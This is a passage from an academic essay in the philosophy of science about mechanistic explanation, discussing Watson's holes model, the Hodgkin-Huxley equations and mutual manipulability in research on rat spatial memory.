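Machamer and colleagues include the account based on holes among the false descriptions that still make a phenomenon intelligible, because the parts and activities described would lead to that phenomenon. They call this account an explanation, though an incorrect one.

In *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, Craver (2014) rejects theories that begin with how people represent a phenomenon, including the one in his earlier paper with Machamer and Darden. He defends the "ontic" view that mechanisms themselves explain things, and points out that we naturally speak of phenomena whose explanations nobody has discovered. For example, we can say that in 1950 protein synthesis had an explanation that biologists were still looking for. This way of speaking makes little sense if an explanation exists only once someone has produced it.

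Craver also imagines a teacher who tells a class that black holes inside cells produce nerve impulses. The students follow the lecture and repeat it in the exam, but they have "only the illusion of understanding". By this standard, Watson in 1954 did not understand how cells order amino acids, however clear the idea of amino acids fitting into holes seemed to him. His case is a harder test than Craver's because molecules really do fit together, while cells contain no black holes.

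Bechtel defends the opposing "epistemic" view. Illari (2013), in *Mechanistic Explanation*, quotes his claim that explanation is "fundamentally an epistemic activity performed by scientists". On this view, representations explain phenomena, because a mechanism helps nobody understand them until someone describes it. Bechtel also objects that a mechanism may have disappeared while the phenomenon remains. Illari's example is messenger RNA, which cells usually break down soon after use, though the protein survives. This does not seem a serious problem for Craver, because by "explains" he means roughly "is responsible for", and messenger RNA can be responsible for a protein that outlasts it.

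Bechtel and Craver disagree about what explanations are, but both would reject the holes as a good explanation of protein synthesis. The holes were clear and gave biologists something to reason with, but Illari argues that by "understanding" Bechtel means success in grasping how the world works, not a feeling of clarity. Bechtel also requires researchers to match each operation in a mechanism to a working part, ideally one they can identify by independent methods, and nobody identified the holes.

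Illari builds her reconciliation on this agreement. She proposes that philosophers ask what makes a mechanistic explanation good, and answers that it must meet two kinds of constraint. The ontic constraint is that it should describe the entities, activities and organisation that produce the phenomenon. The epistemic constraint is that scientists should be able to understand it, communicate it and use it in further research. A scientist who points at something in a laboratory and says "that thing is doing it" may be right, but tells us very little. A small child who is told that mummy is getting fat because there is a baby in her tummy learns something, although her mother isn't getting fat and the baby isn't in her stomach.

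Craver thinks the ontic constraint is more fundamental, because expecting a phenomenon is not enough to explain it. Illari replies that one could argue for Bechtel in the same way, since identifying a cause is not enough either if nobody gains any understanding. Each argument assumes that one aim of explanation comes first, and she sees no reason to grant either assumption. She adds that the constraints are hard to separate in practice, because what scientists find intelligible changes as they learn about the world. Research on protein synthesis supports this point. The success of the double helix encouraged biologists to look for complementary surfaces, which led them first to the holes and then to paired bases.

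The reconciliation works as an account of good explanations, but Illari deliberately leaves open what makes something an explanation at all. Readers could accept everything she says and still disagree about whether the holes explained protein synthesis badly or not at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the stricter view that a failed explanation does not explain: "Explaining is what happens when apparent explaining succeeds."

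The stricter view fits the history better. In 1955 biologists had two proposals for how cells order amino acids, and they did not know whether either one explained it. The looser view is plausible mainly because the proposal involving holes also offered an answer to a second question, how a nucleic acid could order amino acids at all. Such an answer can help a research programme even if cells use some other method. But it can also be wrong, and Watson and Orgel's attempt to build the holes suggests that this one was.

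### How much error an explanation can contain

Idealisation is a problem if explanations have to be correct, because scientists routinely explain things with models they know to be false in some respects. A physicist may assume a plane without friction, and a physiologist may treat a nerve fibre as a perfect cylinder. Hempel's requirement that every premise be true would rule out such models. Craver answers that an idealised model can convey true information about a mechanism without being a true representation of it, sometimes because a false assumption makes an important feature easier to see. He therefore contrasts how-possibly models with models that are how-actually "within the limits of idealization".

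Crick's description of proteins contains a small idealisation. He wrote that every molecule of haemoglobin in a person's blood has exactly the same sequence of amino acids, then called this an overstatement, because cells must sometimes make mistakes, such as putting valine where isoleucine belongs. A schema that assigns exactly one protein to each sequence of bases is therefore wrong about some molecules. It can still explain why nearly all molecules have the sequence they do, because it is right about what determines the order of the amino acids.

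The same reasoning applies, less comfortably, to the holes. The description based on them was wrong about how RNA orders amino acids, but right that the order of RNA's bases determines the order of the amino acids, which was enough to explain some results. Crick describes experiments in which Fraenkel-Conrat combined the RNA of one strain of tobacco mosaic virus with the protein of another and infected a plant with it. The new viruses closely resembled the strain that had supplied the RNA. Someone who believed in the holes could have explained this correctly by saying that the RNA determines the composition of the protein, as long as the explanation did not rely on the holes.

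A false description can therefore truly explain one phenomenon while only appearing to explain another. Whether it explains a phenomenon depends on whether it is right about the features responsible for that phenomenon. Errors about other features may do no harm. To tell which features are responsible, we need the test of relevance that the account of the sodium channel lacked.

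## The Hodgkin-Huxley equations: accurate prediction without the parts

Watson's description of holes in RNA named parts and activities that cells turned out not to use. In 1952 the Cambridge physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the nerve impulse. These equations, by contrast, predict the electrical behaviour of a nerve fibre accurately but contain almost nothing about the molecules responsible for it. The work won Hodgkin and Huxley a share of the 1963 Nobel Prize, yet philosophers still disagree about what the equations explain.

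The phenomenon is the action potential, a spike in the voltage across a neuron's membrane. Hodgkin and Huxley studied it in the squid giant axon and found that it depends on the membrane's conductance, or how easily ions can cross the membrane. Sodium ions flow in and the voltage rises, then potassium ions flow out and it falls. But the voltage also changes the conductance, so cause and effect are hard to separate while an axon is firing. Hodgkin and Huxley therefore used a voltage clamp, which holds the voltage at a chosen value and measures the current needed to keep it there.

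### The membrane-current equation

Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, write the total current *I* through a square centimetre of membrane as the sum of four currents:

I = C_M dV/dt + ḡ_K n⁴(V − V_K) + ḡ_Na m³h(V − V_Na) + ḡ_l(V − V_l)

Here *V* is the difference between the membrane's voltage and its resting value. Hodgkin and Huxley counted it as negative when the membrane depolarises, the reverse of the modern convention.

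| Term | Current | Quantities |
|---|---|---|
| C_M dV/dt | charge that the membrane stores or releases as its voltage changes | C_M is the membrane's capacitance, its ability to store charge |
| ḡ_K n⁴(V − V_K) | potassium | ḡ_K is the maximum conductance, n⁴ the fraction of it in use, and V_K the voltage at which potassium has no net flow |
| ḡ_Na m³h(V − V_Na) | sodium | as for potassium, with m³h as the fraction in use |
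| ḡ_l(V − V_l) | a small leak of chloride and other ions | ḡ_l is constant |

The last three terms are versions of Ohm's law, in which a current equals a conductance multiplied by a driving voltage. What is distinctive about the model is how *n*, *m* and *h* behave. Each lies between 0 and 1 and changes according to an equation of the same form. For *n* it is

dn/dt = αₙ(1 − n) − βₙn

where αₙ is the rate at which *n* moves towards 1 and βₙ the rate at which it moves towards 0. Both rates depend on the voltage. When the membrane depolarises, *m* rises quickly and turns the sodium current on, *h* falls more slowly and turns it off again, and *n* slowly turns the potassium current on. At rest *n* is about 0.32, so n⁴ is about 0.01 and the membrane uses 1% of its potassium conductance. If a clamp depolarises the membrane by 100 millivolts and holds it there, *n* settles at about 0.96, and the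 figure rises to about 86%.

### How Hodgkin and Huxley chose the exponents and rates

Hodgkin and Huxley chose the fourth power to fit the shape of the potassium conductance curve. When the membrane depolarises, the conductance rises after a delay, but when the voltage returns to rest, it starts to fall immediately. A variable that rises as 1 − e⁻ᵗ has no delay, but its fourth power stays close to zero at first. When the variable falls as e⁻ᵗ, its fourth power, e⁻⁴ᵗ, is still a simple exponential with no delay. A fifth or sixth power might have matched the delayed rise better, but Hodgkin and Huxley did not think the improvement was worth the extra complication.

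The cube of one variable described the initial rise in sodium conductance well enough. Hodgkin and Huxley added a second variable, *h*, because the conductance falls again even if the depolarisation continues. Their companion paper reports one of the experiments behind *h*. Depolarising the membrane by only 8 millivolts produced no appreciable inward current, but if it lasted more than 20 milliseconds, it reduced the inward current during a later, larger depolarisation by about 40%. A single variable with a more complicated equation could also have described the sodium conductance, but Hodgkin and Huxley chose two because they were simpler to apply.

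They obtained the rates by fitting one voltage at a time. The final conductance gave the final value of *n*, written n∞, and the best-fitting curve gave a time constant τ. The rates are then αₙ = n∞/τ and βₙ = (1 − n∞)/τ. For a depolarisation of 63 millivolts, n∞ was 0.891 and τ was 1.70 milliseconds, so αₙ was 0.524 and βₙ 0.064 per millisecond. After repeating this for other voltages and other axons, they plotted the rates against voltage and drew smooth curves through them:

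αₙ = 0.01(V + 10) / (e^((V+10)/10) − 1)

βₙ = 0.125 e^(V/80)

The first is one of the simplest functions that fit, and it resembles an equation for a charged particle moving in an electric field. The second is the simplest expression that fit reasonably well. The rates for *m* and *h* came from a similar procedure.

### What the equations predicted

The clamp stops the voltage from changing, so the records Hodgkin and Huxley fitted contained no action potentials. They then used the equations to calculate what an unclamped axon would do, without adjusting any constants to improve the result.

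Hodgkin and Huxley tested their equations by calculating the speed of a travelling spike. The speed was an unknown in the calculation, so they guessed a value and solved the equations step by step. The calculated voltage returned to rest only if the guess was right; otherwise it went towards plus or minus infinity. For an axon with a radius of 0.238 millimetres at 18.5 °C, they calculated a speed of 18.8 metres per second, about 11% below the measured speed of 21.2 metres per second. The calculation used measurements of the axon's radius, internal resistance and capacitance, but no measurements of a moving spike.

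The equations also gave roughly the right threshold for firing (about 6 millivolts, against 8 in the experiment) and the right period after a spike during which an axon cannot fire again. But they predicted too large an exchange of potassium across the membrane during an impulse, and Hodgkin and Huxley had no satisfactory explanation for this.

Hodgkin and Huxley suggest that potassium might cross the membrane only where four particles are all in the right position. If *n* is the chance that any one particle is in position, *n*⁴ is the chance that all four are. Similarly, *m*³*h* could represent three particles that let sodium through and one that blocks it. But they warn that equations of a very different form would probably have predicted the nerve's behaviour equally well, and that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had in mind.

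Hodgkin and Huxley are more confident in the next paragraph of their paper, where they consider it established that fairly simple permeability changes in response to changes in voltage are "a sufficient explanation" of the wide range of phenomena they had calculated. They therefore claim to have explained the spike by the permeability changes, but not to have explained those changes.

### Craver's case against the equations

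Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), emphasises the warning and concludes that the equations do not explain the action potential. He defended the same view in his 2007 book, *Explaining the Brain*. One of his comparisons is with Balmer's formula for lines in the spectrum of hydrogen,

λ = 3645.6 k²/(k² − 4)

which gives wavelengths in ångströms for whole numbers *k* above 2. With *k* at 3, it gives about 6,562, the wavelength of a red line, but it contains nothing about why hydrogen emits red light. Craver calls a description like this a phenomenal model, because it reproduces a phenomenon without revealing anything about the mechanism. Unlike a mechanism sketch, a purely phenomenal model describes no parts at all.

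Craver mainly argues that fitting a curve does not identify a mechanism. If several sets of equations fit equally well but suggest different arrangements of particles, or none, a good fit does not show which arrangement the membrane has. Craver quotes the neuroscientist Michael Mauk, who points out that lookup tables could have replaced the expressions for the conductances. The picture of moving particles was therefore a how-possibly description at best. Biologists later found that the potassium channel has four subunits, but these do not move across the membrane. Craver considers the partial match a coincidence. This seems fair, since Hodgkin and Huxley chose the fourth power over the fifth for convenience.

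Craver also argues that an equation does not distinguish causes from effects. The length of a pendulum determines its period, but we can calculate either from the other. He is right that the membrane-current equation also needs a causal interpretation, but this objection is less damaging because Hodgkin and Huxley had experimental support for one. When they lowered the concentration of sodium outside the axon, the sodium current reversed direction but followed the same time course, which suggested that voltage rather than current controls the membrane's permeability.

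Craver argues that it matters whether a model that predicts well also explains, because knowing the mechanism helps us control a system when conditions change. He cites experiments by Daniel Povinelli in which chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a tube with a trap in its floor. Three of the seven learned to insert the stick at the end farther from the peanut. They didn't understand why this rule worked, and they kept following it after Povinelli turned the tube over so that the trap was on top and harmless.

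Hodgkin and Huxley knew that ions cross the membrane and that their movement makes up a current. Craver grants that the equations carry "considerable explanatory weight" when combined with such knowledge. His objection applies most clearly to the equations for *n*, *m* and *h*.

In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, Kaplan and Craver (2011) turned this reasoning into a general rule, the model-to-mechanism mapping requirement. A model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to components, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between those variables correspond to causal relations. *Dynamical Models and Explanation* also attributes to them the claim that models explain more as they include more relevant detail, but Craver has since rejected that reading.

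The rule gives a mixed result here. The sodium and potassium terms correspond to separate currents that experimenters can measure, but in 1952 nobody knew which component of the membrane, if any, *n*, *m* or *h* corresponded to.

### Explanation without the parts

James Woodward's account of explanation in *Making Things Happen* (2003) doesn't require a model to describe parts. On his view, an explanation shows what an outcome depends on, which lets us answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. He means the kind of dependence that interventions reveal. An intervention on a cause must affect the outcome, if at all, only by changing that cause. Lengthening a flagpole lengthens its shadow, but lengthening the shadow by moving a lamp doesn't change the pole. Forcing a barometer's needle down doesn't cause a storm. Woodward can therefore handle these classic counterexamples to the covering-law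 model without mentioning mechanisms.

The Hodgkin-Huxley equations do well by this standard. Suppose an experimenter uses a current to make the inside of an axon 30 millivolts more negative than usual, waits, and then switches the current off. The equations predict a spike, and real axons often produce one. In the equations, the spike occurs because the extra negative voltage lowers *n* and raises *h*, and both take time to recover. When the voltage reaches its resting value, less potassium than usual is flowing out and more sodium is flowing in, so the membrane continues to depolarise until it fires. Balmer's formula allows no comparable experiment, because it has no variable that anyone could manipulate to change the spectrum.

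Weber (2006), in *Causes without Mechanisms*, uses Woodward's criteria to argue that the model is explanatory because its generalisations hold under interventions, even though Hodgkin and Huxley fitted parts of it to data and made false assumptions about the mechanism. He seems right about the fitting, since how scientists find a generalisation does not determine whether it is true or causal. Weber had earlier defended a version of the covering-law view. Craver, in *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model*, agrees that the model looks like a "dream case" for that view, but denies that deriving the spike from laws is enough to explain it.

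Arnon Levy objects that Craver has mistaken a deliberate abstraction for a gap. In *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, Levy agrees that the model doesn't explain how the conductances change, but he thinks it answers a different question, how events at many separate molecules add up to the behaviour of a whole cell. To answer it, we need to know only that the membrane contains many gates, that each is either open or closed, and that each responds to the voltage independently of the others. The shape of the gates doesn't matter. If a patch of membrane has 10,000 gates and each has a 20% chance of being open, the number open will usually be within a few dozen of 2,000. Random events at single gates therefore produce a smooth current, and m³h can be read as the proportion of sodium gates that are open.

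Levy finds some evidence for this picture in the 1952 paper. Hodgkin and Huxley had once thought a carrier molecule might move sodium across the membrane, but such a carrier would have produced an outward current before the inward one, and they found no such current. They also noted that temperature strongly affects how fast the sodium conductance rises but barely changes its maximum, which makes sense if warmth speeds up the gates without adding any. Stronger evidence came in 1980, when Sigworth and Neher recorded currents through single sodium channels. The currents switched on and off in steps at irregular times, but the sum of several hundred recordings resembled the smooth current of a whole cell. These experiments did not require knowing the structure of the channels.

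According to Levy, this abstraction made the model useful beyond the squid. In 1971 Connor and Stevens added a second potassium current to describe neurons in gastropods (snails and slugs), and others have since adapted the framework to many kinds of neuron. Levy also suggests, citing Kenneth Schaffner's 2008 work on "emergent simplifications" in neurobiology, that adding up many small events may help explain the role of physical laws in such models. He thinks mechanists overlooked this kind of explanation because they tend to picture machines, in which each part has its own place and task, and because their opposition to the covering-law model made them wary of mathematics.

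Levy is right that the structure of one channel would not by itself explain how thousands of channels produce a spike. But the equations do not imply that there are separate gates. The same curves could describe a membrane whose conductance varied smoothly everywhere, and Levy admits that Hodgkin and Huxley never stated the gating picture explicitly. So the equations explain the whole cell's behaviour only together with the gating interpretation, which later experiments confirmed. Craver had already allowed that interpreted equations could help explain, so he and Levy are closer than they first appear. They disagree mainly about whether the explanation was completed by discovering the structure of the channels or by recording from single channels.

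### Two kinds of question

Craver also accepts Woodward's account of causation, so he can't simply reject the interventionist defence of the model. In *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, Siegel and Craver (2023) argue that the interventionist and mechanistic accounts are compatible. In their view, Woodward and another critic, Michael Rescorla, wrongly assume mechanists think every explanation must describe a mechanism. Mechanists like Craver require this only of what Salmon called constitutive explanations. An etiological explanation can cite an earlier cause without describing the mechanism that links it to the effect.

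Rescorla's example is a model of vision that predicts what people will perceive from the light reaching their eyes and their expectations from past experience. Siegel and Craver agree that such a model can explain why someone saw a green circle, because different light or different experience would have led to a different perception. But the model can't explain why the visual system combines light and expectations in this way, because that is the fact it describes. To explain that, we need to know how parts of the brain do it.

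Siegel and Craver's distinction applies easily to the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which they do not discuss. The equations help explain why an axon fired after a shock, because they show that a weak enough shock would not have made it fire. But the equation for *m* does not explain why depolarisation raises the sodium conductance. It gives only the size and speed of the rise, so it has the same defect as the law about opium and sleepiness, although it is far more precise and useful.

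The equations do better on another constitutive question, how an axon produces a spike at all. They divide the total current into sodium and potassium currents and show how the timing of each contributes to the rise and fall of the voltage. Siegel and Craver interpret the mapping requirement as needing only some information about the underlying mechanism, which the equations provide here. By that standard, the equations partly explain the spike but don't explain the conductance changes, which is close to what Hodgkin and Huxley claimed.

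*Mechanisms without mechanistic explanation* (2019) disputes that constitutive explanation is a separate kind of explanation. It argues that if a mechanism's components are just causal steps between its input and its output, describing them does not explain a whole by its parts in any distinctive way. On this view, studying the steps is valuable because it shows the conditions under which the input will keep producing the output. This argument would weaken Siegel and Craver's reply to Woodward, but it would not make the Hodgkin-Huxley equations any more complete, because they leave out many of those conditions.

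For example, the sodium channel has a ball, attached by a protein chain, that blocks the channel soon after it opens. Craver notes that cutting the chain could prevent the blocking. A modeller who already knew this could represent the cut by holding *h* at 1, but nobody could predict the cut's effect from the equations, because they have no variable for the chain. The equations also treat V_Na and V_K as constants, so they describe how the axon uses differences in sodium and potassium concentration to fire, but not how it maintains those differences.

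The membrane-current equation also has no term for the small current that the gates themselves produce. Hodgkin and Huxley realised that if charged particles moved within the membrane to let sodium through, their movement should produce such a current, but they found no sign of one. Later researchers detected this "gating charge", and Craver reports that in the standard textbook model it equals the charge that the channel's rotating helix moves across the membrane. Any account of how the gate opens has to accommodate this charge. But it apparently plays no part in the nerve cell's electrical activity, so an explanation of the spike can leave it out.

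## Spatial memory in rats: which parts belong to the mechanism

It seems right to leave the gating charge out of an explanation of the spike because the charge apparently makes no difference to the spike. Mechanists have tried to turn this sort of judgement into a test of which parts belong to the mechanism for a phenomenon. They call this relation constitutive relevance. Craver and Darden used spatial memory in rodents as an early example. It is a good example because neuroscientists have damaged the relevant parts of the brain and have also recorded from them while animals find their way around.

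### Experiments that change a part

Much of the evidence comes from a test that the neuroscientist Richard Morris introduced in the early 1980s. A rat is placed in a pool of cloudy water with a platform hidden just below the surface. The rat starts from different points on the edge, so it can't learn one fixed route and has to use landmarks around the room. With practice, a normal rat swims almost directly to the platform.

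In 1982 Morris and colleagues compared normal rats with two other groups. One had lost the hippocampus, a curved structure deep in the brain. The other had damage only to the cortex above it, which surgeons have to cut through to reach the hippocampus. The rats without a hippocampus took much longer to find the hidden platform than either of the other groups. But they soon learned to swim to a visible platform about as quickly as the rest, so the lesion had not simply made them poor swimmers or indifferent to escape. When the platform was removed, normal rats kept searching where it had been, while the rats without a hippocampus did not favor that spot.

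A lesion removes everything that a structure does, so later experiments targeted something smaller, the NMDA receptor. This receptor is a channel that opens when the neurotransmitter glutamate binds to it, but only if the receiving cell is already depolarised. It helps produce long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of the connection between neurons, which many neuroscientists suspected was how animals store memories. In 1986 Morris and colleagues infused rats' brains with AP5, a drug that blocks the receptor. The rats learned the position of the hidden platform poorly but could still learn to tell two visible platforms apart, as rats with hippocampal damage can. The drug also blocked long-term potentiation in the hippocampus. Its mirror-image form, which barely affects the receptor, did not impair learning.

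AP5 spreads through much of the brain, so this experiment did not show which receptors mattered. In 1996 Joe Tsien, Patricio Huerta and Susumu Tonegawa bred mice that lost a gene for an essential part of the receptor, mainly in CA1, a region of the hippocampus. Connections in CA1 no longer showed long-term potentiation. The mice were poor at finding a hidden platform but normal at learning to swim to a visible landmark.

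Other results made the receptor's role less clear. In 1995 David Bannerman and colleagues found that if rats had learned one pool before receiving AP5, the drug hardly impaired their learning of a second, although learning the second pool still required the hippocampus. The CA1 knockout mice also lost receptors in the cortex as they aged. And in 2012 Bannerman's group reported that mice without NMDA receptors in two regions of the hippocampus, including much of CA1, learned the hidden-platform task as well as normal mice. They did worse than normal mice when the pool contained two identical markers and only one showed where the platform was. So the receptors may matter less for learning where a place is than for choosing between cues that look the same. The hippocampus is clearly part of the mechanism for finding the platform, but the role of its NMDA receptors depends on what the animal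 has to do.

### Experiments that engage the whole

In the other kind of experiment, researchers record what an animal's parts do while it navigates. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported recordings from 76 units (mostly single neurons) in the hippocampus of rats that were free to move. Eight of them fired only or mostly when the rat was in a particular part of the testing platform. Neuroscientists now call such neurons place cells. In 1993 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded between 73 and 148 hippocampal neurons at once and could work out a rat's path from their firing.

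These recordings show that place cells carry information about where the rat is, but not that the rat uses it. O'Keefe and Andrew Speakman came closer to testing this in 1987. They trained rats to remember, once the landmarks had been removed, which arm of a maze contained food. When a rat chose the wrong arm, its place cells tended to fire as though the maze had been rotated so that the chosen arm was the correct one. The firing therefore matched the rat's choice rather than its true position, although something else could have caused both the firing and the choice.

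Thomas McHugh and colleagues combined the two methods by recording from the CA1 knockout mice. They found in 1996 that the mice still had place cells, but each cell fired over a less sharply defined area, and cells for similar places fired together less reliably.

### Mutual manipulability

Recordings and lesions can each help with the other's weakness. A recording may pick up a by-product. A lesion may remove something the animal needs for almost everything it does. Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, treat a deficit after a lesion as only prima facie evidence that the damaged part is a component, because the part might be a background condition. Craver's 2007 book proposed combining the methods in his mutual manipulability account. Şerban and Holm, in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, attribute the account's popularity partly to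 how well it seems to fit the way life scientists experiment.

Let *S* be a system, ψ-ing the behaviour we want to explain, *X* an entity and φ-ing its activity. In the pool, *S* is the rat, ψ-ing is finding its way to the platform, *X* is the hippocampus and φ-ing is the firing of its place cells. As Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, restate the account, three conditions are together sufficient to establish that *X*'s φ-ing is relevant to *S*'s ψ-ing:

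1. *X* is part of *S*.
2. Under the conditions that the request for an explanation concerns, some change to *X*'s φ-ing changes *S*'s ψ-ing.
3. Under the same conditions, some change to *S*'s ψ-ing changes *X*'s φ-ing.

The changes must be ideal interventions in Woodward's sense. If one sets φ to φ₁, ψ must take a value *f*(φ₁) that depends on φ₁, and if one sets ψ to ψ₁, φ must take a value *g*(ψ₁) that depends on ψ₁.

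The hippocampus meets all three conditions. It is inside the rat, removing it disrupts the search for the platform, and sending the rat somewhere else changes which place cells fire.

Craver also wanted the account to separate components from background conditions. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) cites his example of the beating heart of a person completing words from their first few letters. Nobody could do the task with a stopped heart, so the second condition holds. But the task doesn't seem to change how the heart beats, so the third fails.

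The rat is a harder case because swimming makes its heart beat faster. If the phenomenon is swimming to the platform, the heart meets all three conditions and counts as a component. To exclude it, we have to define the phenomenon more narrowly, as choosing where to swim. If an experimenter moves the platform so that the rat swims just as far in a different direction, different place cells will fire along the way, but the heart will beat much as before.

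Even then, the conditions do not strictly exclude the heart. Write *B* for success in the bottom-up test (changing the part changes the whole), *T* for success in the top-down test, and *R* for relevance. Setting aside the requirement that *X* be part of *S*, Craver's account makes two claims:

*B* and *T* → *R*

not-*B* and not-*T* → not-*R*

The heart passes the first test but fails the second, so neither claim applies. Craver and colleagues accept that relevance is indeterminate in such cases.

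In 2007, however, Craver ruled parts out when they failed only one test. He argued, for example, that the increase in blood flow during a cognitive task is not part of the mechanism, because preventing it would not stop people from performing the task. Baumgartner and Casini object that a merely sufficient condition can't support this conclusion. They also point out that Craver wanted to distinguish good explanations, which include all and only the relevant components, from bad ones. He needs a necessary condition as well to do that.

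Requiring a part to pass both tests would exclude the heart and the blood flow, but it would also exclude some components. Edvard Moser and colleagues found in 1995 that rats could still learn the pool task with only about a quarter of the hippocampus, as long as the remaining tissue was at one particular end. Removing a small piece may therefore not affect a rat's learning, even if the rat normally uses that piece. Craver and colleagues give the example of the kidneys. Both regulate the concentration of the blood, but either can do so alone if the other is missing.

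### Whether a whole can act on its parts

A deeper objection to the top-down test is that it seems to require a whole to cause changes in its own parts, which most philosophers deny can happen. If changing the rat's navigation changes its place cells, navigation seems to cause the cells to fire, yet their firing is part of the navigation. Craver and Bechtel quote David Lewis, who said that speaking a whole sentence does not cause someone to speak its first half. They add that causes usually come before their effects and that causation usually runs in one direction, whereas a whole and its parts change together and depend on each other.

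Craver and Bechtel reply that talk of top-down causation combines a causal claim with a claim about parts and wholes. Releasing a rat into the pool causes activity in its eyes, muscles and brain, and this activity causes place cells to fire. The firing is part of the rat's navigation. On this analysis, the whole rat has no causal influence on its neurons.

This removes the mystery but leaves a problem for Craver's third condition, because an ideal intervention on the whole may affect a part only through the whole. In Romero (2015), in *Why There Isn't Intel-Level Causation in Mechanisms*, the difficulty takes the form of a conflict between three views: Woodward's theory of causation, mutual manipulability, and the claim that there is no causation between levels. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, develop the argument in detail:

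1. A whole cannot change its behaviour unless at least one of its parts changes what it does.
2. A whole does not cause changes in its parts.
3. So anything that changes the behaviour of the whole must also change a part, by a route that does not pass through the whole.
4. An intervention that does this is not ideal, so nobody can satisfy Craver's third condition.

Philosophers call an intervention "fat-handed" if it changes more than one causally relevant variable at once. Baumgartner and Gebharter's example is touching a mimosa plant, which makes its leaves fold. The folding consists of a release of potassium ions in certain cells, a drop in the pressure inside them, and the collapse of the surrounding tissue. Because the folding consists of these changes, a touch that makes the leaves fold can't affect the cells only by way of the folding. Since they read mutual manipulability as a necessary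 condition too, Baumgartner and Gebharter conclude that, without changes to Woodward's theory, either nothing is ever constitutively relevant or constitution is a kind of causation.

Craver and colleagues agree that the third condition needs rewriting but don't think fat-handedness is the real problem. A fat-handed intervention normally misleads us because it changes a rival cause. If a drug disrupts memory and also weakens a rat's legs, the rat may be slow to reach the platform for either reason. The firing of place cells is part of navigation, so it isn't a rival cause.

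Michael Baumgartner instead suggests that if nobody can change a phenomenon without changing its parts, this could be what makes them its parts. On the theory that Baumgartner and Casini defend, the components of a phenomenon form a set that meets four conditions. Its members are located within the phenomenon in space and time; every cause of the phenomenon also changes at least one member; no member is redundant; and the second condition still holds however many more causes of the phenomenon researchers consider. Unlike Craver's account, this theory gives a necessary as well as a sufficient condition for being a component. But nobody can examine every possible cause of navigation, so scientists can only gain confidence that a part qualifies by repeatedly failing to find a cause that changes no member of the set.

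### Components as causal links

Craver and colleagues instead identify components using the process between an input, ψᵢₙ, and an output, ψₒᵤₜ. A component is whatever lies causally between the two. In the pool, the input could be the rat's release into the water at a certain point, and the output its arrival at the platform. Totte Harinen had proposed a similar view, and in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness* (2014) accepted its surprising consequence that many relations between levels are causal.

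With the phenomenon stretched out in time, an experimenter no longer has to intervene on a whole with respect to its parts. Craver and colleagues ask for three experiments:

- **Inhibit the part.** Start the process while preventing *X* from φ-ing, and find that the output changes or does not occur.
- **Stimulate the part.** Make *X* φ, and find that the output occurs.
- **Start the process.** Produce the input, and find that *X* φs when the output occurs.

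They add that the activity must match across the experiments, in kind and roughly in amount. In their example, brushing a roundworm's head makes a neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation can kill that neuron. But brushing never raises the firing to the level that kills the neuron, so the firing does not link brushing to the neuron's death.

Research on rodents now includes all three kinds of experiment. Lesion studies are the first kind and recordings are the third. The second kind was missing until 2020, when Nick Robinson and colleagues used light to stimulate selected place cells in mice running along a virtual track. When they activated a small number of cells associated with the place where the mice received a reward, the mice became more likely to lick for it elsewhere. The experimenters chose cells they had already recorded on the same track, so the stimulation matched natural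 activity much better than passing a current through the whole hippocampus would have.

But the three experiments used different animals, tasks and surroundings, and Baumgartner and Casini show why this matters. They describe a system in which the input can affect the output through φ or through another intermediate, ω. Each variable is either on (1) or off (0), and a background condition δ can take three values:

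ω = 1 if ψᵢₙ = 1

φ = 1 if δ = 1, or if δ = 3 and ψᵢₙ = 1

ψₒᵤₜ = 1 if δ = 1 and ω = φ = 1, or if δ = 2 and φ = 1, or if δ = 3 and ω = 1

Suppose researchers inhibit φ when δ is 1. The output disappears, so φ passes the inhibition test. If they stimulate φ when δ is 2, the output occurs, so φ passes the stimulation test. If they start the process when δ is 3, they detect both φ and the output. The values of φ match, so φ counts as a component. Yet the input never affects the output through φ. When δ is 1, φ is on regardless of the input. When δ is 2, the input cannot turn φ on. When δ is 3, the output depends only on ω.

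One could answer this example by requiring researchers to run all three experiments under the same conditions, since φ does not pass all three tests at any single value of δ. Craver's original account already referred to the conditions relevant to the request for an explanation. But the requirement is hard to meet in practice. Rats swimming in a pool, rats walking on a platform and mice running through a virtual corridor may not use the hippocampus in the same way, and the studies of NMDA receptors show how much a small change in the task can matter.

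Baumgartner and Casini also object that the new account changes the subject. Tapping a worm on the head changes the input, but it doesn't change how the worm responds to taps. Changing that might require rewiring its brain. The new account makes constitutive explanation a form of causal explanation, in line with Weinberger's argument in *Mechanisms without mechanistic explanation*. Gillett (2020) says in *Why Constitutive Mechanistic Explanation Cannot Be Causal* that it is plausibly a category mistake to treat the relation between parts and wholes as causal. The disagreement has little effect on which experiments a neuroscientist should do, because on either view the experiments test causal claims about successive stages of a process.

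Craver and colleagues want their account to admit stable structures as components, such as the bottom bracket of a bicycle, which holds the spindle between the pedals. Without the bracket, pedalling would not move the bicycle, but pedalling doesn't change the bracket, and stimulating the bracket doesn't make the bicycle move. They say the bracket lies between pedalling and moving because it is part of an event that lies between them. Baumgartner and Casini reply that this puts the bracket between them in time and space, but not causally. If every standing condition of an intermediate event counted as a component, so would gravity and the friction of the road. In the rat's case, its heart and the temperature of the water would count too. Baumgartner and Casini note that Craver could once have excluded gravity by requiring components to be parts of the bicycle, but the new account drops that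 requirement.

### Components as members of sufficient sets

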